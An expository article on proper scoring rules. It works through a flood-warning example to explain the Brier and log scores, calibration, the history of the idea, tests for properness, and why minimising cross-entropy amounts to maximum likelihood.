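# Proper scoring rules, and how losses based on decisions can be made proper

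## Grading a probability after the event

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the rule converts that probability and the outcome, wet or dry, into a number. Meteorologists devised early scoring rules to check their own forecasts. Economists use scoring rules to find out what people believe, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers use them to fit models to data. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists flood risk, renewable energy, financial risk and epidemics among the fields where forecasters now routinely issue probabilities. The public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus also grade their users with scoring rules. Much of the theory concerns rules that are *proper*, which roughly means that a forecaster cannot expect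 a better grade by stating a probability other than the one they believe.

### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose a river authority decides each evening whether to warn a town about flooding the next day. A false alarm (a warning with no flood) causes a loss of 1 unit, from closed shops and moved cars. A missed flood causes a loss of 4 units. There is no loss if the authority warns and a flood comes, or if it doesn't warn and no flood comes. Tonight the authority's forecaster believes the probability of a flood tomorrow is 0.3.

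If a flood comes, that does not make a forecast of a 0.3 chance of flooding wrong, because an event with that probability can easily happen. A dry day would not have made the forecast right either. A single outcome can contradict a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 1.

Collecting many days like this one and counting the floods works only if enough such days exist, and the more a forecaster knows about a case, the fewer cases resemble it. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this in 1971 with an example that Sono (2006) quotes at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on Savage's article. A recently married couple, the Smiths, are awaiting a birth, and someone wants the probability of quadruplets. Savage, who was no expert, had read enough to expect about two sets of quadruplets in the next million American births. An expert would also consider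 that Mrs. Smith is herself a twin and a very young bride, and nobody can assemble a large number of births that match hers in those respects.

Scoring rules avoid this problem by grading each forecast against its own outcome and then averaging the grades. The cases can be completely different from one another, and no two need to have the same forecast.

### Loss and expected loss

The forecaster states a probability q for the flood and believes a probability p. The outcome y is 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule, or loss, assigns a number L(q, y) to each pair of forecast and outcome, and lower numbers are better throughout.

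Before the outcome is in, the forecaster can only work out an average over the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems:

expected loss of q under p = p × L(q, 1) + (1 − p) × L(q, 0)

One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between q and y. If the forecaster reports 0.3, the loss is 0.49 if the flood comes and 0.09 if it does not, so the expected loss under p = 0.3 is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A report of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.16 with a flood and 0.36 without one, so the expected loss under the same p is 0.30.

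On any one day, the worse forecast can easily get the lower loss. Suppose each day independently has a 0.3 probability of a flood, and one forecaster always states 0.3 while a rival always states 0.6. On a single day, the rival gets the lower loss if there is a flood, which happens 30% of the time. Over ten days, the rival needs at least five floods to have the lower average loss, which has a probability of about 15%. Over a hundred days, the rival needs at least 46 floods, which has a probability below one in a thousand. Averaging therefore helps distinguish better forecasters from worse ones, though it doesn't make any single forecast testable.

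Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through a small example with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the one-sided score. On that scale the ten forecasts averaged 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by stating 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42. A constant 0.2 would have scored 0.44. Half of 0.42 is 0.21, the score in the flood example, because both cases involve an event that happens three times in ten and a forecast of 0.3.

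The doubling does no harm, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the ranking of possible reports. Flipping the sign is also harmless as long as everyone knows about it, and papers differ on which sign they use. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind an influential 2007 article, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, lower is better in most of the more recent literature. A reader who moves between the two conventions has to change "maximise" to "minimise" and swap convex functions for concave ones.

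An average loss depends on how hard the cases were as well as how good the forecaster was. If a town floods on one day in a hundred, anybody who states 0.01 every day will have an average squared difference of about 0.01. That is far below the 0.21 that a perfectly informed forecaster can expect on days when the chance of a flood is 0.3. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

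The loss could grade the authority's decision instead of the probability the forecaster stated. It would be 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed flood, whatever probability led to the decision. A forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 0.3 would want the authority to issue a warning, because the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with a warning and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 without one.

### A person reporting and a model learning

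This mathematics applies to two different activities, one of which is deciding what probabilities to quote. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe this decision as a game between "You" and Nature. You quote a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, Nature reveals its value, and You receive a penalty that depends on the quote and the value. According to decision theory, You should quote the distribution with the smallest expected penalty under Your own beliefs. Whether that distribution matches Your beliefs depends on the rule that sets the penalty.

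The other activity is fitting a model, where nobody has beliefs to hide. Suppose the river authority records the river level each evening and whether a flood followed. A model turns a river level into a probability q, and fitting the model means choosing the parameters that minimise the average loss over the record. Nobody observes p, the true frequency of floods at a given river level, because the record shows only whether a flood followed each evening. But as the record grows, the average loss of a given model settles towards its expected loss under p. Minimising the average loss therefore tends to pull the model towards p, provided that the loss is suitable and some setting of the parameters can reproduce p. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting statistical models, is the special case in which the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened.

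Simulation lets us look at p directly. In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, a set of lecture notes from Edinburgh, Lindgren (2026) generated 20 data points from a known process, fitted a model of the right form to them, and graded both the model and the true process with a loss that depended on the predicted mean and variance. On those 20 points the fitted model scored 0.943 and the true process 1.002, where lower is better. The model did better because it had fitted chance variation in the small sample. On 2,000 fresh points, which covered a wider range of inputs, the true process scored 1.082 and the fitted model 1.510. This is why people grade models on data not used for fitting.

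The letter p can mislead because it stands for both the forecaster's belief and the actual frequency of floods. Suppose floods follow half of the evenings on which the forecaster believes p = 0.3. The forecaster expects an honest report of 0.3 to have an average squared difference of 0.21. Over many such evenings the average will be about 0.29, whereas a report of 0.5 would have given 0.25. An honest report is the best the forecaster can do with their beliefs, but the outcomes may still show that those beliefs are poor.

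Some people object to the idea of a true probability. On the personalist view, which Savage held, a probability is a person's considered opinion, and there is no further fact for it to match. Lindgren grants that there may be philosophical objections to a "true" model but keeps it as a theoretical construct. Very little of the mathematics depends on this dispute, because the formula for expected loss is the same whether p is a belief or a frequency.

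### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability q they use, the event happens in a fraction q of the cases to which they give that probability. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster says 70%, and on 20% of the days for which they say 20%.

Brier published an early check of this sort for 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed about 7% of the forecasts below 0.20, which is reasonable, but only half of those at 0.80 or above. Rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

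Calibration alone is a poor grade, though, because a forecaster can be calibrated while giving almost no information. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and one forecaster says 0.3 every morning. A second says 0.9 on a quarter of mornings and 0.1 on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone planning a picnic. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome distinguishes them, at 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second.

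### Where the idea came from

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts. Some complained that a forecaster could study the scoring system instead of the weather and issue whatever forecast would score well, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". He thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible in general, to design a scheme that had no undesirable influence on the forecaster, but achievable when forecasts are given as probabilities. The Bureau had already tried the new score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some of the criticism it received to forecasters' disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

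The British statistician I. J. Good came to the problem from the theory of rational behaviour. In a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, he proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. The lecture was published in 1952 and reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. Later authors credit the 1952 paper with the logarithmic score.

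John McCarthy's 1956 paper dealt with how to pay a weatherman for forecasts. As McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the client pays according to the probabilities the weatherman assigned and the weather that followed. The payment has to give the weatherman a reason to state his actual probabilities. It should also give him a reason to carry out, at his own expense, the experiments the client would have chosen. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy also admitted in the letter that the paper contained an error affecting the case of only two possible kinds of weather. Waghmare and Ziegel still credit the paper with the first clear statement of what it means for a scoring rule to be proper. The term "proper" came later, apparently from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

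Savage's article appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. He had in mind consulting experts, such as a weatherman about rain, a doctor about recovery or a geologist about whether there is oil underground. He thought experts should give their own probabilities as numbers rather than answer yes, no or maybe. He also hoped that regular practice with scoring rules would help people overcome the vagueness of their own opinions, but conceded that this would be hard to test. The applied literature has since grown a great deal. *An Overview of Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Carvalho, 2016) analysed 201 articles from 1950 to 2015 that used these rules to measure the accuracy of forecasts or to induce people to report their private information honestly.

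## What proper and strictly proper mean

An obvious way to grade a probability is by its distance from the outcome. If the forecaster states 0.3, the loss is 0.7 when the flood comes and 0.3 when it doesn't. Statisticians call this loss, |y − q|, the absolute error. Its expected value under a belief p is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

For a fixed p, this is a straight line in q. With p = 0.3 it equals 0.3 + 0.4q, so the expected loss is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.3 and 0.30 for a report of 0. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting that a flood is impossible, despite believing that its probability is 0.3.

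Expected absolute error is a straight line in the report, so when the line slopes, its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 0 for any belief below 1/2 and 1 for any belief above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the line is flat, and every report gives the same expected loss. The slides of a university course, Introduction to Machine Learning, use this calculation as their negative example. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, conclude that absolute error is a loss for classification, because minimising it identifies the likelier outcome but not how likely that outcome is.

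Intuition is a poor guide to whether a loss is proper, so it is safer to have an exact definition and a way to check it. The formula here raises no suspicion, since the loss is zero for a perfect forecast, grows steadily with the error and treats the two outcomes alike.

### The definitions

Write L(q, p) for the expected loss of reporting q when the belief is p. A loss is *proper* if, for every belief p and every report q,

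L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p)

A loss is *strictly proper* if L(p, p) < L(q, p) whenever q differs from p. An honest report is always among the best under a proper loss, and it is the only best report under a strictly proper one.

A loss is proper only if honest reporting is optimal for every belief. Under absolute error, a forecaster who is certain of the outcome does best by saying so, and one who believes 1/2 loses nothing by saying 1/2, but a forecaster with any other belief does better by misreporting it. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules designed with decisions in mind, explicitly states both definitions for general distributions, not only for those that put all the probability on one outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel want the permitted range of forecasts stated clearly, because a loss can be proper on a narrow range and improper on a wider one. For example, absolute error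 would be strictly proper if forecasters could only believe and state 0 or 1.

A loss that is proper but not strictly proper can give a forecaster little or no reason to be honest. A loss of 5 units whatever the forecast and the weather is proper, because an honest report has the same expected loss as any other. Border mentions constant scores for this reason in *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of economics lecture notes. A less trivial example is a loss of 1 when the forecast falls on the wrong side of 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.3 from any report below 1/2, so 0.3 is among the best reports, but 0 and 0.49 are equally good.

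*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, includes an exercise in which students show that, under a proper loss, a forecaster with the right probability beats one with a wrong probability in the long run. This is true only if the loss is strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.3 and the two forecasters say 0.3 and 0.1, the loss that checks only which side of 1/2 a forecast is on always gives them the same score.

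### A derivative test for two outcomes

A convenient test came out of research on examinations. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) describe a scheme in which students assign probabilities to the possible answers instead of picking one. They require that a student at any level of knowledge can maximise the expected score only by reporting honest probabilities. For questions with two possible answers, they derived a necessary and sufficient condition for this. Buja and colleagues give the usual version today, which Reid and Williamson (2018) follow in *Composite Binary Losses*.

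Suppose that L(q, 1) and L(q, 0) vary smoothly with q, and write L′(q, 1) and L′(q, 0) for their slopes. If honesty is optimal at a belief p between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected loss must be zero at q = p:

p × L′(p, 1) + (1 − p) × L′(p, 0) = 0

Since this has to hold at every p, we may as well write q for p. Rearranging gives

−L′(q, 1) / (1 − q) = L′(q, 0) / q

Call the common value w(q). Substituting it back into the expected loss shows that the slope at any report q is

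(q − p) × w(q)

If w(q) is never negative, the expected loss never rises as q increases towards p and never falls as q increases beyond p, so it reaches its minimum at q = p. A smooth loss is therefore proper exactly when the two ratios agree for every q between 0 and 1 and their common value is never negative. It is strictly proper if, in addition, there is no interval on which w is zero throughout. If w were zero between 0.2 and 0.4, for instance, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.3 could state any value in that range with the same expected loss.

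For absolute error the ratios are 1/(1 − q) and 1/q, which agree only at q = 1/2. For the squared difference both are 2. Buja and colleagues considered the losses |y − q|^r for every positive r. The ratios are then r(1 − q)^(r − 2) and r q^(r − 2), which agree everywhere only when r = 2, so the squared difference is the only proper loss in this family. A larger r moves the best report towards 1/2, and a smaller r moves it towards the nearer of 0 and 1. For a forecaster who believes 0.3, the best report is about 0.40 when r = 3, about 0.16 when r = 1.5, and 0 when r is 1 or less.

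The test also works backwards, as a recipe. Choose any positive function w, then find two losses with the slopes that it dictates. Taking w(q) = 6q gives

L(q, 0) = 2q³ and L(q, 1) = 1 − 3q² + 2q³

This odd pair encourages honesty, though few people would guess it. With p = 0.3, a report of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.273, compared with 0.300 for a report of 0 and 0.408 for a report of 0.6. Shuford and colleagues say their method produces a virtually inexhaustible supply of such losses, including asymmetric ones like this.

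A report q close to the honest report p raises the expected loss by roughly ½ × w(p) × (q − p)². In the example, w is three times as large at 0.9 as at 0.3, so a small error at 0.9 raises the expected loss about three times as much as the same error at 0.3. Buja and colleagues also interpret w(q) as the weight that a loss puts on decisions whose probability threshold is near q.

### Losses from concave curves

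The derivative test works only for smooth losses and two outcomes. A more general characterisation is named after Savage, although McCarthy stated a version of it without proof in 1956. Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971, the same year as Savage's article. Border calls the proof "surprisingly easy", and for two outcomes a picture is almost enough to prove the result.

Put the belief p on the horizontal axis and the expected loss on the vertical axis. Once the forecaster has fixed a report q, the expected loss is a straight line in p, which runs from L(q, 0) at the left edge to L(q, 1) at the right edge. Each possible report has its own line. Now draw the curve

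H(p) = L(p, p)

which gives the expected loss of an honest forecaster at each belief. This is the *entropy function* of the loss. If the loss is proper, the honest report has the lowest line at every p, so H runs along the underside of the whole collection of lines. A curve of that kind is always concave, which means that it never sags below a chord between two of its points. The line for report q meets the curve at p = q and never goes below it, so it is the tangent there. Reading off the height of the tangent at the two edges, where p is 0 or 1, gives the loss itself:

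L(q, y) = H(q) + H′(q)(y − q)

Conversely, any concave curve H gives a proper loss through this formula. A tangent to a concave curve never goes below it, so no report can have a lower expected loss than the honest one. If the curve has a corner at q, H′(q) can be the slope of any line that touches the corner without going below the curve.

The one-sided Brier score has H(p) = p(1 − p). At q = 0.6 the curve's height is 0.24 and its slope is −0.2, so the tangent is 0.24 − 0.2(p − 0.6). The tangent equals 0.36 at p = 0, which is the squared error of a 0.6 forecast on a dry day, and 0.16 at p = 1, which is the squared error on a flood day. At p = 0.3 the tangent's height is 0.30 and the curve's is 0.21.

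The gap of 0.09 is the price of reporting 0.6 while believing 0.3. The general name for the gap between tangent and curve is the *divergence*:

d(q, p) = L(q, p) − H(p)

Reid and Williamson identify the extra expected loss from misreporting as a Bregman divergence, a measure of discrepancy common in optimisation. Like a distance, it is never negative and is zero for an honest report, but it needn't be symmetric. Under the loss built from w(q) = 6q, stating 0.6 while believing 0.3 raises the expected loss by 0.135, while stating 0.3 and believing 0.6 raises it by 0.108. Gneiting and Raftery report Savage's result that, for two outcomes, a symmetric divergence must be a multiple of (p − q)².

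Strict concavity means that the curve has no straight stretches. Each tangent then touches the curve at only one point and lies strictly above it everywhere else, so every false report has a higher expected loss than the true one. If the curve has a straight stretch, the reports in it share one tangent and therefore one expected loss, so a forecaster whose belief is in that range has no reason to prefer the true report. The loss that only checks which side of 1/2 the report is on is an extreme case, because its curve, the smaller of p and 1 − p, is two straight pieces that meet at a corner. For smooth losses, Reid and Williamson show that w(q) = −H″(q), so the weight in the derivative test is how sharply the curve bends.

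Concavity also means that, under a proper loss, extra information can never raise an honest forecaster's expected loss. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.3 tonight, and a reading from upstream will soon change that to 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances. Under the one-sided Brier score, the expected loss is 0.21 without the reading and 0.17 with it, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. A forecaster who ignored the reading and still said 0.3 would have the same expected loss as before, and under a proper loss, reporting the updated belief can do no worse. Waghmare and Ziegel prove concavity by essentially this argument. The paper *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* calls the lowest achievable expected loss in any decision problem "generalized entropy", by analogy with Claude Shannon's entropy in information theory.

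With more than two outcomes, the belief is a list of probabilities, H is a curved surface above all such lists, and planes replace the tangent lines. Gneiting and Raftery proved a version of this result that covers continuous quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, where strict curvature again corresponds to strict properness.

### Why a concave curve is not enough

A loss can have a concave honest-report curve without being proper. Absolute error is improper, yet its honest-report curve, 2p(1 − p), is strictly concave. The two-class Brier score, the original version that adds the squared errors for "flood" and "no flood", has the same curve. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out this coincidence in *Properization* and credit it to Parry (2016), in *Linear scoring rules for probabilistic binary classification*.

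The two losses differ in their lines. Here is what each does with a report of 0.3:

| Loss | No flood | Flood | Expected loss if p = 0.3 | Expected loss if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Two-class Brier score | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

An honest report of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.48 under both absolute error and the Brier score. If a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 reports 0.3 instead, the expected loss falls under absolute error but rises under the Brier score. The Brier line for a report of 0.3 has a slope of 0.8, the same as the curve at p = 0.3. The absolute-error line has a slope of only 0.4, so it crosses the curve there and stays below it until p = 0.5. Absolute error therefore fails what Brehmer and Gneiting describe as the tangent condition, which requires the line for each report to be tangent to the curve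 at that point, not just pass through it.

Border warns of a different mistake, in which each line has the right slope but the wrong height. Suppose a client adds a penalty equal to the forecast q to the one-sided Brier score, whatever the weather. Each line keeps the slope of the old tangent but moves up by the penalty. A forecaster who believes 0.3 now does best by stating 0, which avoids the penalty. Border admits to not seeing at first why the theorem has to be worded to rule this out.

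A loss is proper exactly when honest reporting achieves the lowest possible expected loss at every belief. Absolute error fails this condition at p = 0.3, where the lowest possible expected loss is 0.30 but the honest report has an expected loss of 0.42. You can't tell from the concave shape of the honest-report curve whether some other report does better.

### What strictness does and does not secure

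For model fitting, the guarantee applies to a whole population of cases. Suppose the river authority's model assigns a flood probability q(x) to each river level x, and the true frequency of floods at that level is p(x). The expected loss over all evenings is an average of L(q(x), p(x)) across river levels. Under a strictly proper loss, each term is lowest only at q(x) = p(x), so the true conditional probabilities are the unique minimiser, except at river levels that have no chance of occurring. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that includes the converse, that only strictly proper losses have this property for every possible relation between x and the outcome. The probabilities are conditional on the model's inputs. If these include the river level but not the rainfall upstream, the minimiser is the flood frequency at that river level, averaged over wet and dry weather.

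The guarantee requires a model that can produce the right probabilities. Suppose the river is low on half the evenings, with a true flood probability of 0.02, and high on the other half, with a probability of 0.5. A crude model must always give high-river evenings exactly twice the probability of low-river ones. Although the Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, they lead to different forecasts even with unlimited data. Minimising the Brier score gives 0.204 for low-river evenings and 0.408 for high-river ones, while minimising the log score gives 0.186 and 0.372. If a missed flood causes four times the loss of a false alarm, a warning has the lower expected loss whenever the flood probability is above 0.2. The authority would therefore warn every evening if the model were fitted with the Brier score, but only on high-river evenings if it were fitted with the log score, which is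 the right policy given the true probabilities.

This doesn't show that the log score is better in general, since the Brier score would do better with other numbers. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, shows the same sensitivity to the choice of loss when estimating how much more probable a data point is under one source than under another. The true ratio was a step function, but the model could only fit a parabola. Several losses gave visibly different parabolas in the limit of unlimited data, though each would have recovered the true ratio with a flexible enough model. Losses that put more weight on large ratios fitted those ratios better.

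The same thing happens when people rank forecasters. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and two forecasters say 0.1 and 0.5. Each misses by 0.2, so the one-sided Brier score adds 0.04 to the expected loss of both. The log score adds 0.154 for the forecast of 0.1 and only 0.082 for the forecast of 0.5. This fits a result in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) that when two forecasts err by equal amounts in opposite directions, the log score ranks the less informative one higher. If the second forecaster says 0.52 instead, the Brier score ranks the forecast of 0.1 higher, while the log score still ranks it lower. More data will not remove the disagreement, because these are expected losses.

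The disagreement has limits. Buja and colleagues show that under any proper loss the expected loss never falls as the report moves further from p in one direction. All proper losses therefore rank a report of 0.5 at least as high as 0.7 when the truth is 0.3. They can differ in how they rank errors on opposite sides of p, and forecasters whose errors fall on different occasions. Waghmare and Ziegel regard this as unavoidable and conclude that people should choose the loss to suit the application. That seems right, since most competitions don't include the perfect forecaster that a strictly proper loss would identify.

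Strictness ensures that a forecaster who reports the true probability has the lowest expected loss, but the lead can be hard to detect in a small sample. Under the one-sided Brier score, a forecaster who says 0.35 when the truth is 0.3 has an expected loss only 0.0025 higher than one who says 0.3. On a single day, the forecast of 0.3 has a loss 0.0325 lower if there is no flood and 0.0675 higher if there is. It takes roughly 1,300 independent days before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that, when fitting models, different proper losses give different estimates in finite samples, and some are much harder to compute than others.

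A summary of grades from a proper loss can itself be improper. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such scores are generally improper even if the underlying loss is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 0.3, the reference forecast is 0.1, and the skill score is computed from a single day. The score divides the forecaster's squared error by the reference's, which is 0.81 if there is a flood and 0.01 if there isn't. An error on a dry day then counts 81 times as much as the same error on a flood day, and the forecaster's best report is about 0.005. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier score the advantage of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

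## The Brier score and cross-entropy

The two best-known strictly proper losses are the Brier score and the log score, whose average is cross-entropy. The proof that each is strictly proper takes only a few lines, and it also shows exactly how much a false report adds to the expected loss.

### The Brier penalty is a squared distance

For two outcomes, the expected one-sided Brier score of a report q under a belief p is

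p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report. It is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so only the honest report minimizes the expected loss. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected loss, whether the forecast is too high or too low and whatever p is. The second term is the expected loss of an honest forecast.

With more outcomes, the forecaster states a list of probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on that add up to 1, and the original Brier score adds the squared errors for all of them. Each outcome is itself a yes-or-no event, with belief pₖ and report qₖ, so we can apply the two-outcome result to each and add up:

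expected loss = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The first sum is the squared straight-line distance between the two lists. It is zero only if the lists agree on every outcome, so the score is strictly proper for any number of outcomes.

### The log penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

If outcome k happens, the log score is −ln qₖ. Its expected value is the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ. An honest report has an expected loss of −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is Shannon's entropy. Subtracting the second from the first gives the penalty for misreporting:

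Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two outcomes, the slope of the expected loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), so w(q) = 1 / (q(1 − q)). This is always positive, so the log score is strictly proper by the derivative test.

For any number of outcomes, the proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = qₖ/pₖ, multiply both sides by pₖ, and add over the outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible:

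Σ pₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ) ≤ Σ (qₖ − pₖ) ≤ 0

The last step holds because these pₖ add up to 1 and these qₖ add up to at most 1. The left-hand side is minus the penalty, so the penalty can't be negative. It is zero only if qₖ = pₖ for every possible outcome, and then there is no probability left over for the impossible ones. This result is *Gibbs' inequality*. If the forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome they think possible, the expected loss is infinite, so that forecast doesn't minimize it.

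Here are both losses for a forecaster who believes p = 0.3:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Penalty | Expected log score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.090 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.294 | 0.084 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.795 | 0.184 |
| 0.9 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 1.643 | 1.033 |

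When the true probability is 0.3, the Brier score penalizes a report of 0 exactly as much, on average, as a report of 0.6. For a report q close to the true probability p, the average log penalty is roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), which is about 2.4 times the Brier penalty at p = 0.3 and about 50 times at p = 0.01. The log score therefore penalizes mistaking a 1% risk for a 2% risk much more heavily than the Brier score does.

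### Bounded and unbounded losses

The one-sided Brier score can't exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus warns users about this with an example. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The same change improves the Brier score by about 0.0001 or worsens it by about 0.018.

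If a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that then happens, their log loss is infinite, and their average stays infinite however good their other forecasts are. This is harsh but defensible, since a single outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0 or 1. The Brier score is surprisingly lenient. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.1. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which beats the 0.1125 of a forecast of 0.25. Many people would still prefer the forecast of 0.25 because it at least allows for the event, and it also has the better expected log score.

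When a loss is unbounded, one bad record can dominate the average. Suppose a clerk records a flood by mistake on an evening when the model gave a flood a probability of 0.001. The log loss for that evening is 6.9, while the Brier score is just under 1. Dawid and Musio analyse the same problem for continuous measurements by calculating how far a little contamination at one value can move an estimate. Estimating the centre of a normal distribution by minimising the log score gives the ordinary average, which a single extreme reading can move by any amount. With the quadratic score, a continuous relative of the Brier score, the effect of the contamination is bounded.

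### Scores that depend only on what happened

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Statisticians call such a score *local*. The Brier score for several outcomes also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares six people's forecasts for a football match that Brazil wins. One of them gave Brazil 0.5 and the other two results 0.25 each, so the squared errors add up to 0.375. If this person had put the remaining 0.5 on one other result, the sum would have been 0.5. The log score is 0.693 in both cases.

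With only two outcomes, every score is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. With three or more, the log score is essentially the only smooth proper score that is local. For example, keeping only the Brier score's term for the outcome that happened gives a local score, but not a proper one. If the loss were (1 − qₖ)² when outcome k happens, a forecaster who believed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would do best by reporting about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03.

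To see why only the logarithm works, suppose that the loss is f(qₖ) for some smooth function f. If an honest forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability from outcome j to outcome k, the expected loss changes at the rate pₖf′(pₖ) − pⱼf′(pⱼ), which must be zero if honesty is optimal. With three or more outcomes, pⱼ and pₖ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, since the other outcomes can take the rest. So x f′(x) must have the same value for every x between 0 and 1. (If two values of x add up to 1 or more, comparing each with a small enough third value shows this.) Call this value −c. Then f′(x) = −c/x, so f(x) is −c ln x plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition only relates f′(p) to f′(1 − p), and the Brier score and many other losses also satisfy it.

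For continuous quantities, a slightly weaker requirement also allows scores that depend on the forecast density and its derivatives at the observed value, as Dawid and Musio describe. The simplest is the Hyvärinen score, which stays the same if we multiply the density by a constant, so it is useful for models whose densities are known only up to a constant that is hard to compute. Waghmare and Ziegel note that minimising it is equivalent to score matching, a technique behind many recent advances in machine learning.

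A local score gives no credit for a near miss. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, the score is the same whether the forecaster put the remaining probability near 19 or near 5. When Metaculus surveyed its users about questions with numerical answers, many found this counterintuitive, but they were fairly evenly split on whether to change it, and the site kept its local score. The Brier score over separate temperature bands wouldn't help, because it ignores the order of the bands. The *continuous ranked probability score* rewards near misses by applying the Brier score to the question "will the temperature be at most x?" and adding up the results over all values of x.

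### Why minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood

Suppose the river authority has a record of n evenings, and its model gave probability r₁ to what happened after the first evening, r₂ to what happened after the second, and so on. If the evenings are independent once we know the river levels, the model gives the whole record the probability r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. This product is the likelihood, and

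−ln(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) = −ln r₁ − ln r₂ − … − ln rₙ

The right-hand side is the total log loss, so the parameters that make the record most probable are the ones that minimise it. Dividing by n to get the average does not change which parameters these are.

Suppose floods followed three of ten evenings, and a model gives the same probability of a flood every evening. If that probability is 0.3, the likelihood of the record is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022, and the average log loss is 0.611. If it is 0.6, the likelihood is about 0.00035 and the average log loss is 0.795. The record is about six times as probable with 0.3 as with 0.6.

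Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that minimising cross-entropy on training data in effect minimises a prediction of the cross-entropy on unseen data. For a very large sample, the average log loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from it. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so maximum likelihood picks the model with the smallest divergence.

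Minimising the Brier score, or any other strictly proper score, would also give 0.3 in the ten-evening example. But cross-entropy has a practical advantage for the many classifiers that compute an unrestricted number z and convert it to a probability by q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the log loss with respect to z is q − y, while the slope of the Brier score is 2(q − y)q(1 − q). If a flood follows a forecast of 0.001, the slopes are −0.999 and about −0.002. Training usually takes small steps proportional to the slope, so it corrects a confident mistake much faster with cross-entropy.

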